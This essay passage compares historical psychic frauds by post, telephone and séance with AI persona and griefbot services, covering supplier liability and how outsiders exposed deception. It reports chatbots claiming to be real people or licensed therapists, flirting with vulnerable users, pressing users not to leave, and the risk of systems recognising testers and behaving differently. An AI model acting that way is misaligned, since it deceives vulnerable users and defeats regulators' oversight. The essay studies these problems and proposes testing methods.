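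A notice to the customer is useless when he is using the imitation to deceive someone else. The notice has to reach the person being deceived. Article 50 does this better than the American laws because it protects anyone who deals directly with the system, not only its user. If a professional's AI clone answers her email by itself, her correspondents should learn that they are writing to software. If she copies its draft into a message and sends it herself, they are no longer dealing directly with the system, and the duty probably does not apply. A fraudster who plays a cloned voice over the telephone will not announce it, and the person who answers cannot check for a hidden mark. Marking can help platforms and investigators trace a recording after the victim has lost money.

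Some disclaimers protect only the seller. One way to recognise them is to ask whether the business would lose its customers if they all read and believed the notice. An honest griefbot company would lose few, because its customers already know that they are talking to software. A psychic who tells widows that their husbands are in the room would lose most of hers if they believed the words "for entertainment only". She relies on customers ignoring the label, but can still point to it if one of them complains.

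The same question applies to a chatbot that claims a therapist's licence beneath a warning that everything it says is fiction. The company can hardly cite the warning as proof that users understood if its records show them asking the bot about their medication. A regulator could also ask a sample of customers what they think they are paying for, and disregard the notice if many are wrong.

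## Psychic businesses run by post and telephone, and the companies that served them

The operators of the "Miss Cleo" telephone line, reputedly the largest psychic service in America around 2000, put "for entertainment only" in their advertisements, in small print that appeared only briefly. The FTC sued them in February 2002 over callers' telephone bills and didn't contest the label or the claim to psychic powers.

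Psychic businesses run by post and telephone are a closer precedent for AI personas than parlour séances. A telephone network or mass mailing could reach a million customers, each of whom thought the message was for her alone. These businesses also needed other companies to find customers, carry the messages and collect the money.

### Miss Cleo's telephone line

Access Resource Services and Psychic Readers Network, two Florida companies with the same address and directors, ran the line. In their television advertisements, a woman with a Caribbean accent read tarot cards for callers, usually in three or four minutes. Viewers who rang a toll-free number for a "free reading" learned that they had to dial a second, premium-rate number, which typically cost $4.99 a minute after the first few minutes.

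According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2002), the second call went to one of a network of contract workers around the country. The worker asked for the caller's name, birth date, address and email, read them back slowly and checked the spelling, which often used up the free minutes before any psychic reading began. Workers earned a bonus for each new address, and the companies used the addresses to send letters from "psychics" with urgent news.

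A computer ranked the workers by how long they kept callers talking and sent calls first to those with the highest averages. Workers whose average fell below a minimum, often twelve or fifteen minutes, could lose the work. The line usually cut callers off after an hour, by which time they owed up to $300. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that customers paid $60 on average, the price of about twelve minutes at the full rate.

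The FTC alleged that workers kept callers on the line by telling them that time on hold was free or that they had been awarded extra minutes. The ranking system would have encouraged such lies even if no manager had suggested them. An AI company that keeps whichever version of a persona holds users longest could end up with one that tells similar lies, even if the company never instructed it to.

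The complaint's six counts covered false offers of free readings, lies about the cost of staying on the line, demands for money that people did not owe, phone calls that customers could not stop, advertisements that hid the price, and threats to damage people's credit records. None of the counts concerned psychic ability, and the FTC could prove them all from bills and recordings, without a witness who had believed the card readings.

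Florida brought its own case against Youree Dell Harris, who played Miss Cleo, and, according to Fox News, challenged her to prove that she was a renowned shaman from Jamaica. ConsumerAffairs' *Miss Cleo Settles for $500 Million* mentions a birth certificate showing that she was born in Los Angeles. An official could check her claim to be from Jamaica without deciding whether tarot works, just as an official could check a chatbot's invented therapist's licence.

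In November 2002 the companies settled. According to FTC officials, they agreed to give up the premium-rate business, return uncashed cheques, pay $5 million and cancel an estimated $500 million in unpaid charges. ConsumerAffairs estimated that the line had billed $1 billion in three years and collected about half. By that estimate, the $5 million was about 1 per cent of what customers had paid, and customers who had refused to pay gained most from the settlement.

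### The letters from Maria Duval

For about twenty years, starting in 1994, a Montreal company run by Patrice Runner sent Americans letters in the name of Maria Duval. The letters said she had had a vision about them. Duval was a real French woman known as a clairvoyant, and she had licensed her name and picture, but she did not write the letters or read the replies.

In *United States v. Runner* (2025), the federal appeals judge Guido Calabresi explains how Runner's business worked. Runner rented lists of people who had bought things by post, and preferred those over 55 with low incomes. The first letter asked the recipient to fill in a questionnaire and sometimes to send up to $20. Staff entered the answers into a computer, which produced a "reading" of sixteen to eighteen pages that combined standard text with text based on the answers. The reading came with a request for $40 for a more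 thorough one. Customers then received dozens of offers, at about $45 each, for as long as they kept responding.

One letter offered a gold ring with a sapphire that Duval had supposedly just brought back from Madagascar. It cost $19, and Runner's company had bought it from a bulk-goods store for $2.81. Another letter promised that a psychic called Patrick Guerin would perform seven ceremonies to make the customer's seven dearest wishes come true. She had only to write the wishes on "precious parchments" and send $45, but nobody performed the ceremonies.

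The Justice Department's *Canadian Man Sentenced for Operating $175M Psychic Mass-Mailing Fraud Scheme* reports that the scheme took more than $175 million from more than 1.3 million Americans. That is an average of about $135 each, although some lost thousands.

The Postal Service took administrative action in 2004, but the letters continued for another ten years, until the government brought civil cases in 2014. In 2016 the Justice Department announced that Duval, Guerin and six others had accepted a permanent ban on using the American mail to advertise psychics, clairvoyants or astrologers. Spanish police arrested Runner in Ibiza in 2018. A jury convicted him on fourteen of eighteen counts in June 2023, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison in April 2024.

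On appeal, Runner argued that he had not harmed anyone. He said that magic obviously does not exist and that his customers had received the hope, mystery and entertainment they wanted. Many of them had bought repeatedly. Justice Jackson had made a gentler version of this argument in 1944, suggesting that the Ballards' followers might be getting the comfort they paid for.

The appeals court rejected Runner's argument in July 2025. It relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, a Supreme Court ruling from two months earlier. Under that ruling, a seller commits fraud by lying about something important to get someone's money, even if he doesn't intend to cause a financial loss. Runner had lied about who wrote the letters and what customers would receive. The judges didn't need to decide whether a psychic can see the future, and they declined to define the word "psychic".

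Runner was convicted for making false offers, just as Miss Cleo's operators had been defeated over false prices. The court left open whether a promise of supernatural help could be fraud by itself. Prosecutors would have had a much weaker case against a sincere psychic who answered every letter herself.

The same reasoning would apply to a griefbot company that promised a persona built from a customer's family letters but gave every customer the same stock mother persona under a different name, and to a service that advertised a human counsellor but supplied software. It would not apply to an honestly advertised griefbot, however strange or upsetting the conversations were.

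### How a form letter was made to look personal

Runner's questionnaires supplied some of the personal detail, and printing supplied the rest. The best description of the printing is in the Justice Department's 2016 *Complaint* in a related case against BDK, a group of Swiss and Singaporean mailing companies. The department alleged that Americans sent BDK $50 million to $60 million a year.

BDK kept a library of template letters from 37 invented senders. "Marie de Fortune", for example, wrote that she had searched the whole United States for a prize-winner without success until she felt strong vibrations at the mention of one name and town. Software filled in each recipient's name and town, and tens of thousands of people received nearly identical letters. The printer added imitation handwriting, signatures and official-looking stamps. Conditions printed in tiny type on the inside of the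 envelope sometimes contradicted the letter.

Some people replied to the imaginary psychics and benefactors with handwritten letters, but the companies that opened the envelopes recorded the payments and threw the letters away.

William Roy had to research his sitters one at a time. BDK could reach hundreds of thousands of people through a rented mailing list, but it knew much less about each of them. A company using a language model could personalize its messages at that scale, because the model can read each reply and write a new answer for very little money. Thousands of matching letters proved that "Marie" had not had a vision about anyone in particular. Messages that a model writes separately will not match, so an investigator would need the company's own records instead.

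### Printers, list brokers and payment processors

Mailers depended on other companies to run these schemes. The BDK complaint lists six trades: the mailers who designed the letters, brokers who found lists of likely victims, printers, mailing houses that posted the letters, "caging" services that opened the replies, and processors that turned the payments into usable money. American officials took action against companies in several of these trades in 2016.

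BDK's broker, Macromark, asked to see the letter before each list rental. It marketed one list as "perfect candidates for all astrology, sweepstakes and opportunity offers". The printer, an Indian company called MOSI, produced about two million packets a month for BDK, roughly half its business. It also asked American mailing houses whether particular letters were too aggressive or illegal. If these allegations were right, neither firm could plausibly claim not to know what the letters were for. According to the Justice Department, a court later issued permanent injunctions, which the defendants accepted.

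The payment processor mattered most because so many schemes shared it. PacNet, a Vancouver company, handled money for more than a hundred mail-fraud campaigns in 2016 alone, according to the Justice Department. The US Treasury declared it a transnational criminal organisation, which froze its American property and barred Americans from dealing with it. The designation was much faster than a trial, but harsh on a company that no court had convicted. Prosecutors charged four of its managers in 2019, but the Justice Department's case page lists them as not yet having appeared in court.

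Removing some of a business's suppliers did not always stop it. American and Dutch authorities acted against several of BDK's caging services in June 2016, but BDK was still using at least one that they had not targeted when the complaint was filed that September.

The supplier most like an AI company was Epsilon, a large marketing firm in Texas. It used algorithms and a database of 100 million American households to predict who would respond to an advertisement. Most of its clients were legitimate, and some were charities. But one of its sales units sold lists of consumers to people who sent fake prize notices and astrological letters, and kept doing so after the authorities had charged or convicted some of these clients.

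The Justice Department's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes* records Epsilon's admission that one of its units sold fraudsters the data of more than 30 million people. Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million, of which $127.5 million was for victims. By 2024 the fund had returned $122 million to more than 200,000 of them, according to the Justice Department's *Former Senior Executive and Former Sales Manager Convicted of Selling Data*. They received about $600 each on average, far more than most victims of fraudulent psychics recover. Epsilon was still in business and could pay, unlike a mailer who had hidden behind shell companies.

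Courts also punished individuals. Robert Reger, the executive who built the unit, received up to 120 months in prison, and the sales manager David Lytle received 48 months, according to The NonProfit Times' *Former Data Executives Sentenced To Federal Prison*. Reger's maximum matched the ten years Runner received for writing and sending the letters.

The telephone companies in the Miss Cleo case faced milder consequences. AT&T and other billing agents passed the charges to local telephone companies, which added them to customers' monthly bills. The FTC did not sue AT&T, which often refunded people who complained. Instead, FTC rules required billing companies to investigate disputes, and a company that failed to do so could lose the right to collect up to $50 per transaction. This gave billing companies a reason to act on complaints without anyone having to prove they knew of a fraud.

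### The companies behind an AI persona

An AI persona service depends on other firms in much the same way.

| Job | Mail and telephone psychics | AI persona services |
|---|---|---|
| Finding customers | List brokers, data companies | Advertising platforms |
| Producing the personal message | Copywriters, printers, telephone readers | Suppliers of language models and cloned voices |
| Delivering it | Mailing houses, telephone companies | App stores, messaging and telephone companies |
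| Collecting the money | Caging services, payment processors, telephone bills | App stores, card and payment companies |

App stores appear twice because they often both distribute a persona and collect its subscriptions, usually for a commission. Like AT&T, they see the complaints and refund requests that customers never send to a regulator.

A model supplier can stop a service more quickly than a court can. Jason Rohrer's griefbot service, Project December, ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. In 2021 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that Joshua Barbeau had used it to talk to an imitation of his fiancée eight years after her death. OpenAI then cut off Rohrer's access. Spitale and Germani say OpenAI was concerned about bots that imitated real people without their explicit consent. The Register reported that OpenAI had also wanted Rohrer to monitor conversations and stop users from making their own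 bots, and that he had refused.

OpenAI did not have to show that Barbeau was deceived or harmed. He wasn't deceived, and he didn't think he had been harmed. A supplier can enforce its terms for any reason they allow, and customers have no right of appeal. In effect, OpenAI temporarily banned one company from openly imitating the dead. Project December came back with other models and still charges a small fee to "simulate the dead". OpenAI later changed its policy to require a label on bots that imitate private individuals, a milder condition that would have let the service continue.

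### Rules and cases against suppliers

The FTC's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, forbids anyone in business to pose falsely as a government body or a company, and lets the FTC seek civil penalties in court. It does not cover a caller who pretends to be somebody's grandson. Even if it covered impersonating individuals, a griefbot openly presented as a simulation would not breach it.

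In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals. It also proposed banning suppliers from providing goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, would be used for unlawful impersonation. An earlier draft had covered suppliers whatever they knew, but the FTC dropped that part after businesses objected that it could make innocent firms liable. The newer proposal would have covered a voice-cloning company that ignored obvious signs of fraud. It does not seem to have become law by December 2026.

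The FTC also tried to hold an AI supplier liable without a new rule. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, of giving its users the means to deceive, because one feature could turn a few words into a detailed customer review full of invented facts. Some subscribers had produced thousands of reviews. Rytr accepted an order to stop selling review generators and paid no fine. Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who thought it wrong to condemn a tool because some people might misuse it. Ferguson later became chairman, and in December 2025 the FTC cancelled the order.

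Section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006 already makes it a crime in Britain to make or supply an article, including software, knowing that it is designed or adapted for use in fraud, or intending it to be used for fraud. The maximum sentence is ten years. The best-known case concerns iSpoof, a website that let paying users make calls that seemed to come from a bank. Police estimated that its users stole at least £43 million in Britain. Its founder, Tejay Fletcher, admitted this offence and others, and in May 2023 a London court sentenced him to thirteen years and four months in prison.

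A company that sold voice clones of people's relatives with a script for requesting bail money would be in Fletcher's position. An ordinary voice-cloning company would not, because its product is also used to read audiobooks and restore speech to people who have lost their voices. A prosecutor would have to show that the company intended the fraud, or else charge it with encouraging or assisting a crime, a separate offence that Fletcher also admitted. One form of that offence applies to someone who believes that the crime will happen and that their act will help.

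American regulators have had more success against firms that carry AI imitations than against firms that make them. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. Lingo had given the calls the highest rating for caller trustworthiness without properly checking who its customer was.

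The most important civil case against a technology supplier is the one against Google in the *Garcia* lawsuit. Megan Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI and knew of the dangers. Judge Conway allowed her to pursue claims that Google had made a component of a defective product and had knowingly assisted the company. Google denied responsibility and was included in the settlement, so no jury decided those claims. As of December 2026, there seems to be no reported judgment that makes a model supplier or a voice-cloning company pay for a customer's fraud.

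### Tools with mostly lawful uses

Ferguson's objection to the Rytr order is serious. Nearly every tool in the table has far more honest users than dishonest ones. A printer cannot investigate every leaflet, and a model supplier that handles huge numbers of messages a day cannot check whether each widower is really writing to his wife. If suppliers were liable for every misuse, they would probably refuse whole categories of customer, with small griefbot companies among the first. OpenAI's treatment of Project December shows how easily this could happen even without a legal threat.

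American courts have mostly answered the objection by asking what the supplier knew and did. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that people who sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers had not joined a conspiracy merely by knowing what the buyers were doing. Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, it upheld the conviction of a drug wholesaler that had sold morphine by post to a small-town doctor for years, in quantities no legitimate practice could use. Officials had warned the company about such sales. The Court also thought the product mattered, because a seller of a restricted drug has more reason to be suspicious than a seller of sugar.

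On that reasoning, a general language model is more like sugar, and a tool that copies a particular person's voice from a short recording is somewhat closer to morphine. In 2025 Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning services and found that four had no effective check that the speaker had agreed. A company whose only safeguard is a tick-box has some reason to know that customers will misuse its service, though that doesn't mean it knows which ones will.

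The Supreme Court has since made clear that a company is not an accomplice merely because it is generally aware that some customers commit crimes. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico argued that American gunmakers knew some dealers were supplying traffickers and failed to cut them off. The Court unanimously dismissed the case because the companies had not taken part in the crimes or tried to make them succeed. An AI company that knows some of its users are fraudsters, but not which ones, is in a similar position.

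Epsilon's managers were not in that position, because they knew which clients were fraudulent and kept helping them choose victims. The equivalent would be an AI supplier whose staff had read complaints about a persona service, knew it was telling lonely people they were talking to a human, and renewed its contract anyway. A supplier that hosts a model can read such complaints and close the account, but a company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot, and it is unlikely to learn enough about a particular user to be liable under this test.

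Epsilon's managers knew about the fraud, but a supplier could deliberately avoid learning about it. American telemarketing rules partly address this problem by covering anyone who substantially helps a fraudulent seller while knowing of the fraud or "consciously" avoiding that knowledge. A regulator could apply the same test to suppliers of AI personas, using warnings, repeated complaints and unusual refund rates as evidence. Macromark saw the letters before it rented out the lists, and a voice-cloning company that receives the fraudster's script along with the recording has nearly as much information.

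Payment firms can also share the loss whether or not they knew about the fraud, as the billing companies did on a small scale in the Miss Cleo era. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people whom a fraudster tricks into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks usually pay half each. The receiving bank pays even if it did not know its customer was a criminal, so it has a reason to find out. A mother who sends money to a cloned voice she takes for her son's would usually be covered. Joan probably would not be, because she meant to pay the griefbot company and the rules exclude ordinary disputes with a seller.

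## Exposure by conjurors, researchers, police and the press

A regulator or a bank can act on a deception only after somebody notices it. Customers of mediums often didn't notice, and those who did seldom went to the police. Much of the evidence came from outsiders who attended séances to catch the medium. One of the earliest was a young zoologist whose complaint led to Henry Slade's conviction in 1876.

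### Slade's slate

Slade, an American, received visitors in an ordinary, well-lit room in London. He showed the visitor a clean slate, then pressed it against the underside of a table with a crumb of slate pencil between them. A scratching noise followed, and when he brought the slate out, it had a message on it.

E. Ray Lankester, a 29-year-old professor at University College London, visited Slade that September and pretended to be deeply impressed. His letter to The Times, *A Spirit-Medium* (1876), describes what he noticed. After showing him the clean slate, Slade nearly always delayed by making excuses, biting the pencil and clearing his throat. Three times Lankester heard a pencil moving on a slate during the delay, and twice he saw Slade's arm move as if writing. He concluded that Slade was writing the longer messages on his knee, hidden by the table, before the spirits were supposed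 to start.

Before testing this theory, Lankester described it in a letter to Serjeant Cox, the lawyer who had urged him to see Slade, and proposed to seize the slate just before the spirits were supposed to begin writing. Four days after his first visit, he went back with a physician, Horatio Donkin. When Slade said the slate was blank, Lankester snatched it and found the message already written on it.

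Lankester then brought a prosecution himself. The Spectator reported two charges, one accusing Slade of using "subtle craft" under the Vagrancy Act 1824 and the other accusing him and his manager, Simmons, of conspiring to defraud. The magistrate, Mr Flowers, dismissed the conspiracy charge during the hearing.

The prosecution called John Nevil Maskelyne, a well-known stage conjuror, who later reprinted a newspaper report of his evidence in *Mr. Maskelyne and Mr. Slade* (1892). He held a slate in place with his thumb, wrote on it with a pencil fixed to a metal cap on his finger, and handed it to Flowers, who read out "The spirits are present." He then wrote the same words with a special pencil and wiped them off with a damp sponge, and they reappeared a few minutes later.

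The Spectator's *The Complexities of Modern Justice* (1876) objected that Maskelyne's ability to perform the trick did not show that Slade had done it. A scientist choosing between fraud and some unknown force would want to know that fraud was possible, but the court had to decide only what had happened to one slate. The writer also warned that the defence would now want to call witnesses to marvels that no conjuror could copy. The defence did call such witnesses, including the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace and a man who said that writing had appeared between two slates he had tied together himself.

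One witness, R. H. Hutton, had tried a better test by giving Slade a locked slate. No writing appeared in it, but Slade's other feats impressed Hutton so much that he still thought he might be seeing something genuine. The Spectator remarked that this did more credit to his candour than to his observation. Hutton was one of the magazine's editors, so he may have written the remark himself.

Slade's solicitor, Mr Munton, made some fair points in a speech printed in The Spiritualist, a weekly newspaper. Nobody had seen Slade write. Lankester had destroyed his notes after writing to The Times, and in court he was unsure which side of the slate the first message was on. But Lankester had predicted that the message would already be on the slate before the spirits supposedly started writing, and it was. His letter to Cox was better evidence than his notes would have been.

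Flowers decided the case on that one event. The Spectator reported that he held that neither the conjurors' skill nor the other sitters' experiences affected it. He sentenced Slade to three months' hard labour and released him on bail to appeal. The appeal went to a court where Cox, who had testified for Slade, was a judge. His colleague Mr Edlin heard it instead.

In January 1877 Edlin quashed Slade's conviction because the written record omitted the words "by palmistry or otherwise" from its description of the offence. He did not find that Lankester had been wrong. Lankester obtained new summonses the next day, but Slade had already left for the Continent, according to The Spectator. A month later the same words were central to Francis Monck's unsuccessful appeal.

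### Jane Yorke's imaginary relatives

The police caught the medium Jane Yorke without needing any knowledge of conjuring. Yorke, a 72-year-old widow, held séances in her basement in Forest Gate, east London. *Forest Gate's unique place in the history of witchcraft* (2016), a local history by E7 Now and Then that draws on the court file, describes sittings of 20 to 25 people, nearly all women, who paid a shilling each. Yorke spoke in a trance through a Zulu spirit guide and claimed to receive frequent messages from Queen Victoria and Arthur Conan Doyle.

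After a complaint, three officers attended in May 1944. Yorke told an inspector that his father had died in the First World War. She told a policewoman that her dead baby was beside her, holding a bunch of roses, and told a sergeant that his brother had burned to death on a bombing mission. The officers testified that none of this was true. When sitters pointed out such mistakes, Yorke blamed the bombing for disrupting her lines of communication.

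Accounts differ on how the officers investigated Yorke. The legal writer James Morton says they had instructions to ask about relatives who did not exist, while E7 Now and Then describes only what Yorke told them. A defence lawyer could say the officers had led her on if they asked about an invented brother, but not if she brought him up herself.

Yorke claimed not to know what she said in a trance. The invented relatives did not prove that she was lying, because a sincere medium would also have been wrong, but they did show that her messages had not come from the officers' dead relatives. This mattered more than an ordinary mistake because Yorke used the same method on real mourners. She told one woman, whose brother had died on a flying mission, that a loved one would have a fatal accident and that she should take care of her husband.

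A jury at the Old Bailey convicted Yorke on seven counts, the last convictions under the Witchcraft Act. Sir Gerald Dodson, who had jailed Helen Duncan that spring, fined her £5 and bound her over for three years.

### What sitters remembered

Lankester and the three officers knew what they were looking for. Researchers have repeatedly found that ordinary sitters, even intelligent and honest ones, give unreliable accounts.

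The first careful evidence came from the Society for Psychical Research, which scholars and Spiritualists founded in London in 1882 to study such claims. One of its investigators, Richard Hodgson, worked with S. J. Davey, an amateur conjuror who had once believed in slate-writing. Davey staged séances for people who didn't know he was using tricks, and they wrote down what they had seen. Wiseman and Morris, in *Recalling pseudo-psychic demonstrations*, summarise the results, which appeared in 1887. Sitters left out important events and put others in the wrong order. Some reports described things that no trick could have done, because they omitted the moment when Davey performed the trick.

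Hodgson concluded that if honest people write such reports about a known conjuror, similar reports about a medium cannot show that the medium is genuine. Wallace instead argued in 1893, according to a catalogue by the Society for Psychical Research, that Davey must have been a medium as well as a clever conjuror.

A century later, the psychologist Richard Wiseman tested whether a medium can talk people into seeing things. *Belief in the paranormal and suggestion in the seance room*, by Wiseman, Greening and Smith, describes eight fake séances at a 1996 convention for people interested in strange phenomena. About 25 people at a time sat in the dark around objects covered in luminous paint. An actor announced that a small table was rising, while an infrared camera recorded that it never moved. Two weeks later, 110 of the 152 sitters returned a questionnaire. Thirty-one per cent said that the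 table had moved, and only 38 per cent were sure that it hadn't. Ten per cent said that a handbell had moved, though the actor had not said it was moving.

The researchers reported that believers in the paranormal were more suggestible, but 36 per cent of believers and 33 per cent of disbelievers said the table had moved. The groups differed more in certainty, since half of the disbelievers firmly denied that it had moved, compared with 31 per cent of believers.

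A second round in 1999 did not repeat the main effect. Only 11 per cent of sitters said that a bell had moved when Wiseman claimed it had, about the same as for an object he made no claim about. But when he told them that a slate was staying still while an assistant moved it about two inches, 86 per cent agreed that it had not moved. They may have agreed because the slate was hard to see rather than because of suggestion.

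Wiseman and Morris found that memory could recover if witnesses learned the truth quickly. They showed 37 students a video of a magician posing as a psychic. Believers at first remembered fewer of the details that gave the tricks away than the other students did, but the gap disappeared once the students heard that it was conjuring. In a second experiment, the students heard this after a delay, and the gap remained. Investigators should therefore talk to a séance's customers as soon as possible, but they rarely did.

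### Tests that did not depend on watching

Eleanor Sidgwick, a leading member of the Society, noticed that the medium William Eglinton produced slate messages only when sitters had to watch him continuously. He failed whenever an experiment made watching unnecessary, for example by sealing the question in an envelope. In 1884 an Indian sitter, B. J. Padshah, tested Eglinton by anonymously sending him a song in Gujarati, a language Eglinton probably did not know, with a translation. Soon afterwards a friend of Padshah's, who knew nothing of this, received Gujarati verses on a slate at a sitting with Eglinton. Padshah recognised the song and his own handwriting.

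The Society's members became disillusioned with mediums who moved objects, but most were impressed by some who only passed on messages, according to Psi Encyclopedia's *Society for Psychical Research (SPR)*. Hodgson himself came to believe in one of the message-passing mediums, Leonora Piper of Boston, after hiring detectives to check whether she was secretly researching her sitters.

In the United States, the magazine Scientific American offered $2,500 in 1922 to anyone who could produce a visible psychic phenomenon under test conditions. George Valiantine, an early candidate, sat in a chair with a hidden electrical contact, which showed that he kept leaving the chair in the dark. The strongest candidate was Mina Crandon, a Boston surgeon's wife known as "Margery", who divided the judges. One of them, the escape artist Harry Houdini, wore a tight bandage on his leg all day to make the skin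 sensitive, and said he felt her foot slide past him to ring an electric bell. At a later sitting somebody found a folding ruler inside the box he had built to restrain her, and each side accused the other of planting it. The magazine never paid the prize.

Houdini also ran an undercover operation. His best investigator, Rose Mackenberg, visited mediums ahead of his stage shows, wearing disguises and inventing dead relatives. One of her aliases was "Frances Raud", or "F. Raud". She was unmarried, but mediums gave her messages from dead husbands and children. She also bought several ordinations as a Spiritualist minister. Houdini then named the local mediums from the stage.

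In 1926 he took this evidence to Congress, in support of a bill to ban fortune-telling for money in Washington, D.C. He threw a crumpled telegram on the table and offered $10,000 to any medium present who could say what was in it. Nobody won the money. Mackenberg caused an uproar by testifying that a medium had told her that senators were among the customers. The bill did not pass, and Houdini died that October. His tests gave good evidence against particular mediums, but a ban on the whole trade would also have covered sincere ones.

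### Whether exposure reduced belief

Even Maggie Fox's confession did not end Spiritualism. On 21 October 1888, forty years after the first raps, she appeared at the New York Academy of Music, said it had all been a fraud, and made loud raps with her toe joints while her sister Kate looked on. A year later she withdrew the confession. She was poor and drank heavily, and a journalist had reportedly paid her $1,500 for the story, so money might have motivated either statement. The demonstration did not depend on her honesty, since the audience had heard the raps. But believers could answer, much as The Spectator had about Maskelyne, that her ability to fake raps did not prove that every rap was fake.

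Spiritualism still went on to peak between the wars. In the 1947 Mass Observation survey, less than three years after newspapers covered the Duncan and Yorke trials, 35% of people said they believed in it. No earlier survey seems to have asked the same question, so belief might have been even higher without the trials.

Exposure can work on an individual, as it did on the students to whom Kuhn and colleagues explained the trick. Readers of a news report about a conviction learn only that one medium cheated. Spiritualists had always accepted that impostors existed. Their leaders, in an open letter that Thomas Brooks read to the Commons in 1950, treated fraud as an imitation of real mediumship, so each new impostor fitted what they already believed.

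Exposure did not reliably end careers. Slade kept working abroad, as William Roy later did at home. Psi Encyclopedia's *Henry Slade* accepts that Slade sometimes cheated but still treats his case as intriguing.

### The costs

Hansard records that Walter Monslow repeated the Spiritualists' complaint about police agents to MPs in 1950. The complaint is unfair in Yorke's case, because she already held public sittings and the officers bought what she sold to everyone else. It is fairer in a case like Mrs Arundel's, where a constable who wanted no advice asked for a reading and the only offence was her giving it.

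Exposure also affected innocent people. Police in several places cited Yorke's conviction to stop Spiritualist meetings that had nothing to do with her, according to E7 Now and Then. The exposers had their own interests too. Slade's trial brought Maskelyne a great deal of publicity, according to The Davenport Collection's *Spirit-writing at Bow Street*, and Houdini's campaign filled theatres.

Newspapers that exposed mediums risked being sued. Louisa Meurig Morris, a medium who preached in a trance in the voice of a spirit called "Power", sued the Daily Mail for libel after it said that she had been found out. In 1932 the jury decided that the paper had made fair comment on a matter of public interest, but also that nobody had proved fraud or dishonesty against her. The judge gave judgment for the Daily Mail.

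Morris appealed and lost. *Appeal Dismissed* (Star, Christchurch, 1932) reports that Lord Justice Scrutton was glad to prevent a second trial, since asking a jury whether there is a God and a hell was "a prospect from which every sensible person recoils". The result protected the press but was hard on Morris, who lost even though the jury had found no proof that she was dishonest. It also shows how much a newspaper gains by having better evidence than an opinion about a trance.

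### Test accounts

Journalists who test AI personas usually have better evidence than the people who exposed mediums, because they can save the whole conversation. In April 2025 a reporter for 404 Media asked Instagram chatbots posing as therapists about their qualifications, and some gave invented licence numbers.

Reuters did the most influential work that year. Its reporter Jeff Horwitz obtained an internal Meta document on what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. Among other things, it permitted romantic or "sensual" conversation with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. Horwitz also talked to Big sis Billie, the persona that had misled the 76-year-old man with dementia. Four months after the man's death, it was still flirting with users and suggesting meetings in person. Later that August, Reuters published the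 results of several weeks of tests of celebrity chatbots on Meta's platforms. Many of them insisted they were the real person. Meta removed about a dozen shortly before the story appeared.

Campaigners and academics have run larger tests. In 2025 two American groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, had adults use Character.AI on accounts registered to children. They counted 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours, about one every five minutes. The groups wanted stricter rules and decided for themselves what counted as harmful, so the total calls for some caution. The Harvard study of chatbots that argue when users say goodbye was more neutral, because every app went through the same test.

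Companies respond to exposure much as mediums did. When The Wall Street Journal published its tests of Meta's chatbots in April 2025, a company spokesman called the scenario so manufactured that it was hypothetical. That objection has some force when a tester pushes a chatbot for hours towards a shocking sentence, but it doesn't apply when the tester simply asks the chatbot whether it is human.

In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 also lets the CMA and trading standards officers buy a product to check whether the seller is breaking the law, so an official could subscribe to a griefbot under an invented name. No official seems to have reported doing this. The law on covert investigations normally requires authorisation for an officer to secretly befriend a trader over several weeks, but it concerns relationships with people, so months of talking to a chatbot probably would not need authorisation.

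### Yorke's trap as a repeatable test

Yorke sat for three officers and got all three wrong. This is not conclusive, because a medium who was wrong only four times in ten would get three in a row wrong about once in every sixteen attempts. Testers can collect a much larger sample from a griefbot by sending it two hundred messages in an afternoon, whereas the police could not practically have sent two hundred officers to a basement in Forest Gate.

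Suppose an official invents a dead woman called Margaret and writes eighty text messages for her. The messages mention her sister, Joyce, and her job in a shoe shop. Margaret has no brother. The official uploads the messages to the service and starts two hundred separate conversations. In half, the official asks an open question, such as who used to come for Christmas. In the other half, the official asks, "Do you remember what your brother Frank said at the wedding?" Each time, the bot either invents a relative, says it doesn't remember, or keeps to what is in the messages. The official also asks about Joyce, because a bot that denied everything would pass the first test but be useless to a mourner.

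The open and leading questions correspond to the two accounts of how the officers caught Yorke, and they need separate scores. A real grandmother might humour someone who mentioned a Frank, so a company could reasonably object to a combined score. It could not use that defence if its bot brought up a dead brother unprompted.

The official can also estimate a margin of error from the count. If the bot invents a Frank in 30 of 100 leading conversations, its true rate is probably between about 21 and 40 per cent. If it does so in none of the 100, the rate is probably below 3 per cent. The official can repeat the test after an update or run it on a competitor's bot, and the company can run it before selling anything. The old problem of intent barely arises, because the rate is direct evidence of whether an advertisement that promises real memories is misleading.

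The same approach works for other claims. A tester can ask a persona whether it is human, ask for its licence number, tell it she wants to cancel, or say she has £40,000 in savings and see whether it mentions an upgrade. These tests suit concealed imitation and pressure selling best. For tools that help customers deceive somebody else, a tester can try to clone a voice without the owner's permission, as Consumer Reports did.

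Short tests will miss some harms. Joan's griefbot began to plead after months of evening conversations, and a widow invented by an official has no such history unless someone writes one. A company could also recognise testers and treat them differently. Eglinton wrote nothing while sitters watched him closely, and in 2015 Volkswagen admitted fitting cars with software that detected emissions tests. Testers should therefore use ordinary accounts, pay with ordinary cards and keep their exact questions secret, and compare the results with a sample of real conversations that the regulator obtains from the company.

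### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Some outside testers now work inside the companies that build the underlying models. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The next month OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, which it can ask to delay publication.

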